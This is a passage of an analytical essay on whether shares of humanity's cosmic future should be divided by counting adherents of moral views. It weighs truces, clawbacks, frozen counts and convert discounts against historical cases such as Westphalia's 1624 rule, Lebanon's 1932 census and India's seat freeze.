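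This argument works best for views with few supporters. If Bob's view already had 50 million supporters, 50,000 more would be an increase of only 0.1%. Very small views are more complicated, because Bob may see some value in what everybody else would build. Suppose he considers it one ten-thousandth as good as his own plan, and only 5,000 people out of 500 million agree with him. A 1% increase in the chance of survival is then worth 11 times as much to him as a 1% increase in supporters. Tomasik thought Bob should still recruit, because a 1% increase in supporters would mean finding just 50 people.

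He also considered the objection that nobody would work on survival if everyone reasoned like Bob. He replied that most people want humanity to survive for ordinary reasons, such as love of their children, and that Bob's choice would hardly affect theirs.

### Christiano's reply

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano found it far-fetched that values spread today would still direct society's resources in the distant future. He also argued that spreading them wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it worked. Under a headcount rule, a conversion would have to last only until the count date, which would weaken the first objection but not the second.

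*Considerations for growing the pie* quotes Christiano's argument that everyone can use their resources to increase either the total available or their own share of it, and that everyone would prefer a world in which people increase the total. Suppose two rival groups have 50 adherents each, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving to divide 1,000 galaxies. Each group has the resources either to raise that chance by five percentage points or to convert ten of the other's adherents. If both work on survival, each can expect 300 galaxies. If both recruit, their gains cancel out and each can expect 250. If only one recruits, it can expect 330 and the other 220.

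Competing for adherents is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had recruited. Christiano wrote that he would often cooperate in such cases, even without any realistic hope that the other side would do the same. He imagined facing a perfect copy of himself made a few seconds earlier, and asked how long the two would have to live apart before he should betray it. As a practical reason to cooperate, he added that people tend to support a project they think is good and resist one that would change the future's values at their expense.

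The thought experiment about copies gives supporters of rival views little reason to cooperate, because they think quite differently from each other. Tomasik made this point himself, and concluded that people who spread values should also help build institutions for compromise. He later added a note disowning his essay "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas". But he still defended persuasion that uses arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they care about.

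### Helping people think and winning them over

Tobias Baumann builds on that exception in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017). He divides the effects of advocacy into two parts. One gives people arguments on both sides and leads them towards the position they would endorse after reflection, and the other merely promotes the advocate's view. He thinks only the second is uncooperative.

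Rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that people can inspect, mostly belongs to the first part. Manipulation, which deceives people or exploits weaknesses in their judgement, belongs to the second, as do slogans and repetition. Tomasik draws a similar line between clear arguments and methods such as ominous music or smears, but lets the listener decide which methods are legitimate. He gives the example of a farmer who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind, so even a sound argument against slavery harms him by his own standards.

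A headcount rule rewards advocates for winning converts, whether or not they help anyone think. If an honest debate splits the twenty undecided people evenly between the settlers and the utilitarians, neither side gains on the other, so neither has much reason to pay for the debate. A side that expects to win the debate might pay for it, but would compare the cost with that of an advertisement.

Baumann also argues that values are almost never exact opposites, so even pure promotion can benefit everyone. Under a headcount rule, only some conversions benefit everyone. Suppose the settlers and utilitarians each consider a galaxy used by the other 30% as good as one they use themselves. Converting a settler then gains the utilitarians the equivalent of 7 galaxies instead of 10, and the settlers lose the same amount. In the contest for 20 undecided people, this overlap would reduce total spending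 from 10 to 7, but one side's gain would still be the other's loss.

His argument works better when the convert was an egoist. If someone who would have kept ten galaxies as a private collection becomes a utilitarian, the settlers gain the equivalent of three galaxies, so they might reasonably be glad the utilitarians campaigned.

### Does competition improve ideas?

People who never have to win others over to their view may never have to explain it. Tomasik notes that organisations competing for donors by argument have to make the strongest case they can, which improves the debate. He also thinks people learn faster when groups try different approaches, much as overconfident founders start companies that more cautious people would not. Baumann adds that it is good for people to have a range of plausible value systems to choose from.

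Christiano opposes moral advocacy but sees a use for competition in general. When he later proposed separating people's reflection from their struggle for resources, he worried that this would remove a check on careless thinking. A community that reasons badly might keep making factual mistakes and commit vast resources to projects that nobody would really like. Today, he wrote, such a community would lose ground to people with more accurate beliefs. A commenter agreed that this was a danger and argued that the standards of evidence we inherited from the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest and live as well as their rivals.

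But the competition Christiano has in mind punishes people whose plans fail. A group that is wrong about engineering or medicine will eventually build bad bridges or lose patients. A conversion race rewards views that spread, whether or not anyone has tested them. Ultimate aims may also have no such test. Tomasik observes that everyone has to adapt to the same physical world, which pushes people towards similar beliefs about it, but he sees no comparable pressure towards the values he cares about.

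In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that false but contagious ideas could win. Some ideas might be so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them, and might also discourage believers from ever changing their minds. They are writing about factual beliefs, but a moral view could spread the same way. It could also depend on a contagious factual error, such as a mistake about which computer programs can feel happiness. People may discover the error if competition lasts long enough, but a view only needs to be popular on the date when adherents are counted.

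Competition therefore seems most useful when people have time to check what they hear and to change their minds again. A campaign that ends with a permanent division of resources gives them little time to do either.

### What a truce would save

If the settlers and the utilitarians agreed not to campaign for the 20 undecided people, and they split evenly, each side would gain ten of them, as in the race, and would keep the 5 it would have spent on campaigning.

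According to Tomasik, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a similar deal in 2008. Charities for and against gun control could each move the same amount of money from campaigning to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that arranged such deals for donors. He suggested that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that the weaker side may not want to admit its weakness by accepting anything other than a one-to-one rate. The two sides' work also may not fully cancel out. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides services to patients as well as lobbying for abortion rights. Some donors may also care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

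Each side also has an incentive to cheat on a truce. Suppose the truce allows each side to spend 1, enough to explain its view to anyone who asks. Each side then wins ten people, for a net gain of 9. If one side secretly spends 3.5, it wins about 15.5 people, for a net gain of about 12.1, and the honest side's net gain falls to about 3.5.

Cheating is less attractive if the two sides will meet again. A cheat gains about 3 once, but loses 4 in every later campaign if the truce collapses for good. Keeping the truce is therefore the better choice as long as there is at least a 43% chance, after each campaign, that another will follow. Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The successful strategies started by cooperating and retaliated if the other player didn't cooperate.

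If both sides know the date of the count, they know which campaign will be the last. Nobody can retaliate after it, so both sides should expect cheating in it. And if they will race in the last campaign anyway, they have no reason to show restraint in the one before, or in any earlier one. AI persuasion makes this worse because its effects fade within months, so the last campaign is the most valuable.

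The two sides could ask a court to deduct shares from a side that cheats, but the court would have to find out what AI systems said in private conversations with millions of people. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* warns that the people who get furthest are often those who tell everyone else to increase the total while arranging to take it for themselves. The commenter has more confidence in binding rules than in trust, and cites free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the developers who helped build it.

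### Why the stronger side may refuse

Some groups would refuse an equal truce because they would do better in a race, as the utilitarians did when they valued the undecided people's shares at 80 and the settlers valued them at 20. But both sides would gain from a truce that gave the utilitarians between 64% and 96% of those shares. The two sides could agree to transfer shares after the count, without telling any undecided person what to believe.

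Tomasik expects rivals to strike bargains of this sort, but they are harder to reach when one side expects to grow. He thinks the small movement to reduce wild animal suffering has great potential, so he wouldn't settle early for minor concessions. He compares the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and admits that waiting can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later its market value was below that offer.

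Both sides may also expect to win. *Effective altruism in a non ideal world* notes that people often overestimate how far their views will prevail in open debate. Suppose the settlers and utilitarians are equally matched, but each believes it is three times as persuasive as the other. Each then expects a net gain of 11.25 from a race for 20 people. Those expected gains add up to 22.5, so no division of the 20 can give both sides as much as they expect from racing, even though an even split would leave each better off than the race would.

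A truce between two groups can also help a third. Suppose the settlers and utilitarians each spend only 1, while the conservationists, who value the undecided just as highly, haven't signed. The conservationists can then spend 4.3 and win nearly 14 of the 20, and the others would soon abandon the truce. For a truce to last, everyone with a realistic chance of winning converts would have to join, including groups that don't exist when the talks begin.

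### Missionaries who divided the map

Protestant missionaries made truces of this kind, which they called comity agreements. According to Nazarene News' *Mission briefing*, several denominations began to make them in the 1800s. Each denomination worked only in its assigned parts of a country, where every church belonged to it. The denominations hoped to avoid duplicated work, competition between churches, and confusion among the people they wanted to convert. *Comity (faith groups)*, a draft encyclopedia article by DonaldRichardSands, adds that missions agreed not to interfere with one another's converts.

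In 1901, for example, American missionaries divided the Philippines by denomination. The Baptists took the western Visayas, others took other regions, and Manila stayed open to all.

Missionaries had good reasons to cooperate. Concordia Theological Seminary's *Cooperation Among Protestant Missionaries* explains that they had little money, few staff, and more than enough work for all of them. A society that gave up one province could find plenty of people to convert in the next. Most societies also thought the others' converts had become real Christians, and nobody was going to divide a fixed prize according to how many converts each society had. Views competing for shares of the cosmos would have none of these reasons to cooperate, except perhaps some overlap in values.

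Even so, many groups stayed out. In 1959, Christianity Today's *Plea to Restudy Missions* complained that some evangelical bodies refused to sign comity agreements because they wanted freedom to follow the Holy Spirit. Some of these groups passed over places with no churches and worked among another mission's converts, hoping to win them over on a minor point of doctrine. In the United States, Time reported that five of the largest members of a 32-body council for home missions agreed to stop subsidising projects that duplicated one another's work. Those five accounted for 55% of Protestant spending on home missions, so even a partial truce could cover much of it.

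Comity also assigned people a denomination based on where they lived. In 1914, mission boards meeting in Cincinnati redivided Mexico among themselves without consulting Mexican Protestants. Some Presbyterian congregations learned that they were now supposed to be Methodist, and many members resented it. Missionaries today prefer to work on shared projects, according to Southern Nazarene University's *Comity or collaboration?*. In Haiti, organisations have jointly drilled wells, imported medicines and distributed 25,000 copies of the New Testament in Creole.

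### The Balamand statement

Catholics and Orthodox Christians attempted a more difficult truce, because each church feared losing members it already had. Since the sixteenth century, several groups of Eastern Christians had accepted the pope's authority while keeping their own forms of worship. In 1946 the Soviet authorities forced the largest of these churches, in Ukraine, to merge with the Russian Orthodox Church. When the Ukrainian church re-emerged around 1989, its members and the Orthodox fought over parishes and church buildings.

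In June 1993 a joint Catholic-Orthodox commission met at Balamand in Lebanon and agreed on a statement rejecting the old Catholic method of seeking unity by bringing Orthodox communities under Rome. The statement also ruled out any attempt by Catholics to expand by winning over Orthodox believers. It recognised that the Eastern Catholic churches had a right to exist and to care for their own members. Individuals remained free to follow their consciences, and bishops were to consult each other before starting new Catholic projects in traditionally Orthodox areas.

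The statement did not end the dispute. Several Orthodox churches had sent no delegates to Balamand, and the monks of Mount Athos and leaders of Romania's Greek Catholic Church rejected the statement. The commission next met in full in Baltimore in 2000, where it failed to agree on the same subject, and it didn't meet again until 2006. In 2002 the Vatican turned its four administrative districts in Russia into full dioceses. The Moscow Patriarchate accused it of seeking converts among the Orthodox, and the Vatican replied that it was serving Catholics who already lived there.

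The Balamand statement allowed conversions but prohibited efforts to cause them, so the Catholic and Orthodox churches could agree about what a priest had done and still disagree about whether he had broken it. It is hard to tell from a priest's conduct whether he is seeking converts, since a parish that serves existing Catholics may also attract new ones. A truce between moral views would probably work better if it limited something visible, such as spending on advertisements.

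### Arguments people would want to hear

When two views agree to stop campaigning, undecided people have no say in the agreement. Some of them might have changed their minds, and been glad of it, if they had heard the other side's case. Under a strict version of comity, someone who grew up in the settlers' territory might never learn why anyone would want to leave the cosmos alone.

A truce also favours views that are already popular. Tomasik calculates that views with few adherents gain the most from advocacy, so they would give up the most by stopping. If the best view had 2% support when the truce began, it would probably still have about 2% on the count date.

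Some of the people with the most at stake in a truce may not belong to any side. In the 1780s, British abolitionists and slave traders could have saved money by agreeing not to campaign against each other, but the agreement would have harmed enslaved people. Baumann credits advocates with at least part of the rise of democracy, feminism and anti-racism. A truce made before those campaigns might have prevented a great deal of moral progress as well as waste.

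This objection is strong against silence but much weaker against a limit on paid promotion. The settlers and utilitarians could each put 1 of the 5 they save into a jointly run programme that presents both cases to anyone interested. If the undecided still split evenly, each side's net gain would be 9, compared with 5 from the race. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues more generally that people with different aims can all gain by jointly funding the aims they share. But whoever ran the programme would have to decide which small views to include, and supporters of the large views would have a reason to keep the small ones out.

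### Making groups return what they gain

A clawback would let people keep arguing but remove the reward for winning converts. If a settler became a conservationist, the conservationists would gain an adherent but have to return the convert's ten galaxies to the settlers. They could still try to persuade people because they thought they were right, and no court would have to monitor their conversations. Forced conversions would gain them no galaxies either, but a group could still increase its share by killing or disqualifying rivals.

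The returned galaxies would have to go to the settlers. If they went to a common fund instead, conservationists who thought settlement harmful would still gain by converting settlers, because each conversion would prevent the settlement of ten galaxies. Undecided people have no former group to repay, so their shares might best go to a fund for shared aims.

A partial clawback would reduce spending on the race only if the prize were small. If groups had to return half of what the 20 undecided people brought in, each side would treat the prize as 10 and spend 2.5 instead of 5. But with a prize of 1,000 and budgets of 9 and 1, a 90% clawback would change nothing, because the remaining prize of 100 would be just large enough for both sides to keep spending their full budgets. A 99% clawback would still leave them spending a combined 3.2 or so out of 10. For something as valuable as galaxies,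 the clawback would have to be almost complete.

A complete clawback faces a version of the objection to a truce. People could hear every argument, but someone who became a conservationist after years of honest thought would still have ten galaxies settled on their behalf. The rule could exempt people who changed their minds without any campaign, but a court would struggle to identify them because nearly everyone gets some ideas from other people.

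Any clawback also needs a record of which view each person held at the start. Groups would try to sign people up before the record closed, and would later pass off converts as lifelong adherents. If the record were accurate and groups returned everything they gained from converts, each view would end up with the share it had when the record closed, apart from changes from births and deaths. A frozen count would produce much the same division without anyone returning anything.

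## Would freezing the count at a fixed date stop the race?

A frozen count is taken once and never updated. Each view keeps the share it had on the chosen date, so later converts add nothing to their new view's share. Whether this stops the race depends on when people learn the date and whether they believe it will never change.

### Future dates, past dates and recounts

Suppose a government announces that it will count adherents in five years. Until then a convert is worth as much as before, so the settlers and utilitarians still spend 5 each on the 20 undecided people. They have no reason to campaign after the count, but by then they have wasted the money. The government could instead draw the date at random and reveal it only afterwards. Groups would still compete, but they couldn't save their efforts for the last few days and would have more reason to seek converts who stay.

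A past date is much better than a future one, because no campaign can change what people believed in 2020. But groups can still recruit in advance if they expect officials to choose a past date later. For example, they might expect officials in 2040 to pick one of the previous ten years, with each year equally likely. If each adherent counts for ten galaxies, someone who converts for just one of those years gains their new group one galaxy on average, and someone who converts for all ten years gains it all ten galaxies. Only a date from before anyone took the headcount rule seriously would be completely safe from this kind of recruiting.

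Groups would also fight over which date to use. If the settlers had 60 adherents out of 100 in 2010 and 50 in 2020, while the utilitarians grew from 20 to 30, the earlier date would give the settlers 100 more galaxies and the utilitarians 100 fewer. In the basic contest, each side would spend 2.5 to get the date it prefers, half of what it would spend competing for the 20 undecided people. The dispute would end once somebody fixed the date.

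Using a past date would also require records, and nobody has ever recorded everyone's moral views. Officials would have to infer them from old surveys and writings, or ask people what they used to believe. Each group would then campaign to persuade people to say they had held its view all along.

Finally, people may expect a later government to count again. With a 10% chance of a recount, a convert is worth a tenth as much as without a freeze, and each side would spend 0.5 on the undecided instead of 5. For a prize as large as galaxies, even a 10% chance could lead both sides to spend everything they had, as they might under a 90% clawback. Converts may also make a recount more likely, since a group that has outgrown its share has more people to demand one.

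### Free pollution permits

Governments face a similar choice of dates when they hand out pollution permits. In an emissions trading system, the government limits total emissions and requires firms to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. It often gives existing firms free permits based on their past emissions, which is called grandfathering. A firm can't get more permits by polluting more if the government uses a fixed past year, but it can if the government keeps updating the year. For example, if a permit costs €80 and each tonne emitted this year earns a firm half a free permit next year, the firm gets back €40 of the cost of emitting that tonne.

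Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, derive the best rule for allocating permits in a two-period model. If the system is small and open, so that an outside market sets the permit price, the best rule for the second period ignores what individual firms did in the first. This result supports a frozen baseline.

They find that in a closed system, where the government fixes total emissions, the best rule can give out permits in proportion to first-period emissions, though not output. Every firm wants to emit more to earn future permits, but the total can't rise, so firms only bid up the permit price. This exception doesn't apply to a conversion race, because nothing limits the total amount of campaigning. Shares of the future should therefore depend only on things that groups can no longer change.

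Even with a fixed baseline, groups can have a reason to inflate their numbers if keeping their share depends on later counts. The European Union based free permits on past output, but took some away from any plant whose current output fell below certain thresholds. Using data on individual plants, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds*, found that when demand was low, cement makers produced extra clinker, the main ingredient of cement, to stay above the thresholds. They estimate that this added 6.4 million tonnes in 2012, or 5% of EU output. Similarly, if a view lost its frozen share once its support had halved, a shrinking group would have a reason to pay people to stay.

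The EU has since moved further from a frozen baseline. Since 2021, it has adjusted a plant's free permits when its production rises or falls by 15%, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. Updating the baseline restores some of the incentive to produce more just to get permits, but never updating it gives shrinking firms permits they don't need and growing firms too few. If the count of adherents were frozen, people would similarly complain that shrinking views kept too large a share of the future and growing views got too little.

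### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined an extreme way to change a count in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010). In 2045, Dr. Evil learns that his rivals are a week away from starting an AI that will follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, giving every human equal weight. He can't build his own AI in time, but he can scan his brain and copy it. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but nearly identical copies compress to little more than the size of one. He makes a trillion copies, each with one unique experience in case the AI ignores exact duplicates. He then stores them all in a compressed archive, leaving everyone else together with less than 1% of the weight.

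One commenter suggested that the AI deter people from trying this by committing to delete all copies of anyone who does. Wei Dai asked why an AI that gave Dr. Evil's copies 99% of the weight would do so, and the commenter conceded the point. Once the copies count, they can outvote any attempt to remove them, so somebody has to settle who counts before the copying starts.

Another commenter considered using an earlier population, perhaps that of 2000, but noted that this would favour groups that had grown quickly between 1900 and 2000. A count from 1900 would favour groups that had grown before then, and so on back through history. The commenter asked why Dr. Evil's growth was any less legitimate than all the growth before it.

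One reply was that Dr. Evil copied himself to gain influence over the AI, whereas the Romans did not destroy Carthage for that reason. The critic who had raised mass murder was not satisfied, because past killings still affect the size of present populations and nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to make up for the loss.

The regress is a strong objection to the claim that an early date is fair, but a weak one to using an early date to prevent a race, because nobody in 1900 could respond to a rule that Yudkowsky first published in 2004. The thread's best suggestion for preventing a race was to use the date the idea was introduced. That is late enough to include many people now alive, and early enough that hardly anyone had tried to exploit it. If the dead still count, that date would also remove the reward for killing everyone who disagrees, which Wei Dai called an easier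 hack.

A similar proposal would start with people born before some year, such as 2005, and let their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. Its author argued for this cautious start because the first group could easily add people wrongly left out, but could not expel trillions of copies who outnumbered it. Someone else objected that children may know things about their own needs that adults have forgotten.

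A rule could discourage copying without fixing a date. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would then have one vote between them. This works well against copying, and a similar rule could apply to children, but it wouldn't stop Dr. Evil from persuading, bribing or threatening other voters.

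Commenters also considered giving less weight to minds that resemble one another. One compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a tiny fringe movement would have nearly as much influence as a major party. Under the headcount rule, this discount would give a large group a reason to split into many slightly different ones.

### Counting the people alive now

Yudkowsky would count everyone alive when the AI starts, mostly because this group is a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. In Arbital's article, he would include even small children and uncontacted tribes, who have no power to fight for a place. They will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them, and leaving them out would complicate the group's boundary.

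He gives a different kind of reason for not counting more widely. If living people would, on reflection, want to give weight to animals or to the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, they can still do so. But if the designers included animals from the start and the animals' extrapolated wishes turned out to be horrifying, people might regret the decision and be unable to undo it.

The commenter who listed rival rules doubted that any of them was a strong Schelling point, and thought the natural way to avoid conflict was to give each person enough influence that they would have no reason to break the agreement.

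The larger difficulty with freezing the count is that the set of people "now alive" changes over time. In 2045 it would certainly include any children whom groups had raised to increase their numbers, and it would include Dr. Evil's copies if they count as people. Somebody therefore has to name a particular day. Yudkowsky's reasons favour a recent day, because the living can object to being left out and the dead can't, but the need to prevent a race favours an early one. A 2005 cut-off would probably leave out more than half of the people alive in 2045.

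### The year 1624 in the Holy Roman Empire

Negotiators used a past date to settle a religious conflict in 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. The war had begun partly as a struggle between Catholics and Protestants in the Holy Roman Empire, which included most German-speaking lands. The Treaty of Osnabrück (translated in German History in Documents and Images) took 1 January 1624 as the standard for church property and worship. Catholics and Lutherans would each keep the church lands they had held on that day until they reached an agreement about religion, or for ever if they never did. Monasteries and hospitals where both lived together had to keep the same proportion of each as in 1624.

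The treaty removed one reward for winning converts, though it didn't count believers. Some Catholic bishops ruled large territories, so Protestants had a great deal to gain if a bishop converted and kept his lands. Under the treaty, a bishop of either faith who converted lost his office and its revenues at once, and the clergy entitled to elect his successor chose someone from his former faith.

An earlier reference date had helped cause the Thirty Years' War. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 used 1552 as its reference date for church property that Protestant princes had taken. Catholics thought this date barred further seizures, while Protestants thought it justified them, according to *Fuchs, Ralf-Peter, Ein „Medium zum Frieden* (Duhamelle, 2010), a review of a history of the 1624 rule. In 1629 the emperor imposed the Catholic interpretation, and Sweden entered the war partly to reverse his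 decision.

Both sides then spent years proposing dates that suited them. According to Landwehr (2012), in another review of the same book, *Fuchs, Ralf-Peter, Ein ‚Medium zum Frieden‘*, negotiators discussed 1555, and the Protestant ruler of Saxony suggested 1620, which the Catholics flatly rejected. Landwehr also describes a treaty of 1635 that settled on 12 November 1627 but had no practical effect. Nobody knows exactly why the two sides finally chose 1624. Duhamelle suggests it may have helped that neither side had proposed it at first and that nobody knew in detail what they would gain from it.

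People negotiating over the future might find such ignorance hard to recreate, since an AI could quickly estimate how large a share each view would get under each date. They could instead draw a past date by lot, which would remove the quarrel over which date to choose. Groups that expected to lose on most dates would still object to the lottery.

After 1648, officials had to find out what the situation had been in 1624. Local people gave them contradictory answers, and the officials disagreed about whether to go by what the ruler had ordered, what the churches had owned or how people had actually worshipped. In 1651 the two sides listed 119 disputed cases and considered only 31 of them settled. In most places people never applied the 1624 rule strictly. The duchies of Jülich and Cleves, for example, used 1651 instead, and the Protestants were still asking for a commission to resolve old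 cases in 1709. Yet the peace between the faiths lasted, and the rule gained authority during the eighteenth century. Even a loosely applied date seems to have helped by giving each side some confidence that the other would not keep taking more.

The treaty also treated individuals differently from institutions. People who adopted a faith other than their ruler's after 1648 could worship at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their faith. Their lord might still order them to leave, but they could sell their property or have relatives manage it. Converts had some freedom of conscience, though they couldn't bring church lands with them. This protection covered only Catholics, Lutherans and Reformed Protestants such as Calvinists. The treaty ruled out toleration of any other religion, so smaller and newer groups had no share.

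### Lebanon's census of 1932

In 1932 the French authorities governing Lebanon counted 861,399 Lebanese and found a Christian majority. At independence in 1943, the country's leaders agreed that the president would be a Maronite (the largest Christian group), the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians received six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims and Druze. This ratio gave them 54 of 99 seats under a 1960 electoral law, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2016).

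Lebanon has never repeated the census. Country Studies, a series of handbooks from the US Library of Congress, explains that the government avoided a new count because Christians, especially Maronites, feared losing their privileges. An official estimate for 1956 put Christians at 54% of the population, but critics pointed out that it relied on welfare records that tended to miss Muslims living far from Beirut. By 1986 the CIA estimated that about 24% of the population was Christian.

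The original count may have been wrong as well. According to The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, scholars suspect that the French deliberately overcounted emigrants, many of whom were Maronites. The political scientist Rania Maktabi argues that Muslims have been the majority in Lebanon since the modern country was founded. If so, freezing the count preserved an advantage that an accurate count would never have given Christians.

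Civil war broke out in 1975 and lasted fifteen years. Muslim demands for a larger share of power were an important cause, along with Palestinian armed groups and foreign intervention. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end the war, divided parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. Sunni seats rose from 20 to 27 and Shia seats from 19 to 27, according to the Peace Accords Matrix, a database of peace agreements. Nobody took a census first, and the new division soon looked out of date too. Voter lists that appeared online in 2016 showed Maronites made up 21% of voters, Shia 29% and Sunnis 28%.

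This history is poor evidence on whether freezing a count stops people from seeking converts, because few Lebanese leave their parents' religious community. It does show that groups unable to gain seats by growing can still argue over who belongs on the rolls. Applicants for Lebanese citizenship today must trace their family back to the 1932 census. Groups that have outgrown their share can also try to overturn the rule, by force if they are strong enough. Supporters of the arrangement say it has kept Lebanon relatively stable since the civil war. Maktabi thinks they exaggerate the danger of a new count, and told The Nation that a census "will not make a revolution".

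### India's temporary freeze

India temporarily froze the population count it uses to divide seats in the lower house of parliament among its states. The constitution originally adjusted each state's number of seats after every census. But the government was also urging people to have fewer children, and states that lowered their birth rates would have lost seats to other states. In 1976 parliament therefore amended the constitution to keep the distribution based on the 1971 census until after 2000. A 2001 amendment extended the freeze until figures are published from the first census taken after 2026.

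The old numbers have become less and less representative. In 1971 Kerala had about 21 million people and Rajasthan 26 million, so each of Kerala's 20 seats and Rajasthan's 25 represented roughly a million people. By 2011 Kerala had 33 million people and Rajasthan 69 million, so each member of parliament represented about 1.7 million people in Kerala and 2.7 million in Rajasthan.

In 2025 the government scheduled the next census for early 2027. As of late 2026, the states are months away from the kind of count that the 2001 amendment requires before seats can be redistributed among the states again. Southern states, where birth rates fell early, have the most to lose, and several of their leaders have asked to keep the old distribution for another 25 years.

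The incentive to grow has already begun to return. In March 2025 Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. K. Stalin, urged newlyweds to have children quickly, because the state could now lose seats as a result of its success with family planning. Probably few couples had a child for this reason, and one baby barely changes a state's population. But political leaders who had a reason to discourage births for decades now have a reason to encourage them. Leaders of moral movements would have a stronger reason to act before a recount, since persuading an adult takes much less time than raising a child.

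### Bosnia's pre-war census

Bosnia shows how freezing the count at a past date can deny people a reward for violence. In its 1991 census, about 43% of the population were Muslims (now usually called Bosniaks), 31% were Serbs and 17% were Croats. The war that began the following year killed around 100,000 people and drove some two million from their homes. Armed forces expelled members of other groups from territory they wanted, and Serb forces did so on the largest scale.

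Under the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, refugees were expected to vote in the municipality where they had lived in 1991, unless they chose otherwise. In 2002 the foreign official who oversees the agreement imposed constitutional changes on Bosnia's two main regions. These required public institutions to reflect the 1991 census until the agreement's provisions on the return of refugees had taken full effect. If Serb forces had expelled the Bosniaks from a town, its administration would still owe Bosniaks their pre-war share of jobs.

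The Dayton agreement still rewarded the expulsions with territory by recognising Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb region that covers 49% of the country. Serbs were only a little over half of the people in that area in 1991, but more than 80% in 2013. Many institutions never met their quotas, partly because so many refugees did not return. A past date can be used to set the shares people ought to have, but someone has to be strong enough to enforce those shares against the people who won by force.

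The quotas could also be gamed, because Bosnian politicians declare their own ethnicity. Some have changed it to qualify for a post reserved for another group. Similarly, if a view's share were frozen, converts would bring it no new galaxies, but people might still join to gain influence over the galaxies it already had. A group with few adherents and a large share would be especially tempting to take over.

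### Changed minds, new people and the dead

If a frozen count holds, people can no longer correct mistakes about what to aim for. If the thirty utilitarians planned to fill their 300 galaxies with a certain kind of digital mind, and then discovered that such minds feel nothing, they could revise the plan, because they would still want the greatest happiness. But if they came to think that happiness was the wrong aim and that the conservationists had been right, their galaxies would still have to go towards happiness, and an organisation would have to pursue an aim that nobody held any longer.

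People who join a growing view may also come to resent the old count. Suppose the conservationists grow from 20 adherents to 60, while the settlers shrink from 50 to 10. The conservationists would still have 200 galaxies, or about 3 each, and the settlers would have 500, or 50 each. The conservationists could then appeal directly to the headcount rule, much as groups that lost out in Lebanon and India could appeal to the principle that seats should reflect population.

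People born after the count have even less influence, because they could never have been counted. This is Hubinger's objection that equal division makes the present generation into oligarchs. A frozen count makes the problem worse, because even the present generation can't change its mind after the date. If humanity settles other galaxies, nearly everyone who ever lives might be born after the count.

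If shares belong to people, there must also be a rule for what happens to them at death. Dividing a dead person's galaxies among all survivors would bring back the reward for killing rivals. Leaving them to the person's view would let the dead go on directing resources forever. Heirs could receive them instead. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* compared a frozen count to a will and noted that, under simple inheritance, children receive only part of their parent's share. A family with ten children would have no more galaxies than a family with one, so groups would gain nothing by having more children. Under a trust that gave every descendant an equal share, large families would gain at the expense of small ones. The commenter also noted that someone who kills another heir usually forfeits an inheritance, though a murder committed before the will takes effect may go unpunished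 unless the will provides for it.

Under simple inheritance, heirs may disagree with their ancestors. If they can use the galaxies as they like, their shares are no longer tied to the views they were allocated for.

### Letting people redirect their shares

A natural compromise would freeze the list of people but not their views. Everyone alive on a past date would receive an equal share and could redirect it whenever they changed their mind. The proposal to divide intergalactic property rights among all humans alive in 2023 works this way. This compromise would be less rigid than the Westphalian settlement, and a group could not gain shares by having more children or making copies of people.

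Letting people keep their shares when they change sides would restart the race to persuade them. A settler who became a conservationist would bring ten galaxies to the conservationists, just as if a new count had taken place that day, so rivals would have as much reason to campaign as before. The fixed list would also help campaigners, because they would know who was worth persuading.

The race could also last longer than a race to win a single count. Campaigners could keep trying to win people back until somebody had used the galaxies irreversibly. Owners might rush to use them up before they, or their heirs, changed their minds. Missionaries would concentrate on people who stood to inherit many shares. For example, someone on the list who was the only heir of two parents and four grandparents would eventually control seven shares, or 70 galaxies.

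Officials could let people redirect their shares only until a certain day, but that would replace the past cutoff date with a future one. They could instead allow each person only one change. This would stop campaigners from winning the same person back and forth, but it would make the first conversion more valuable because the losing side could never reverse it. People who had changed their minds too soon would also be unable to change again.

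Letting people redirect only part of their share would work like a partial clawback. It would reduce spending only if the prize were small, and thoughtful converts would have to leave the rest of their galaxies to a view they now rejected.

No percentage can favour honest persuasion over trickery either, because a fixed date separates conversions by when they happened, not by how or why. If three of a person's ten galaxies follow them when they change their mind, a thoughtful convert can direct three galaxies to their new view, and a campaigner who tricks someone into converting also gains three.

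## Would counting recent converts for less help?

A frozen count ignores everyone who changes sides after a fixed date. A convert discount is milder. It counts a recent convert as a fraction w of an adherent, and w rises to one after a waiting period. If w starts at one half and each adherent brings in ten galaxies, a settler who becomes a conservationist adds five galaxies to the conservationists' share at first and ten after the wait. The discount is meant to make groups less interested in quick conversions, while still eventually counting people who really change their minds in full.

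### Thresholds, gradual rises and averages

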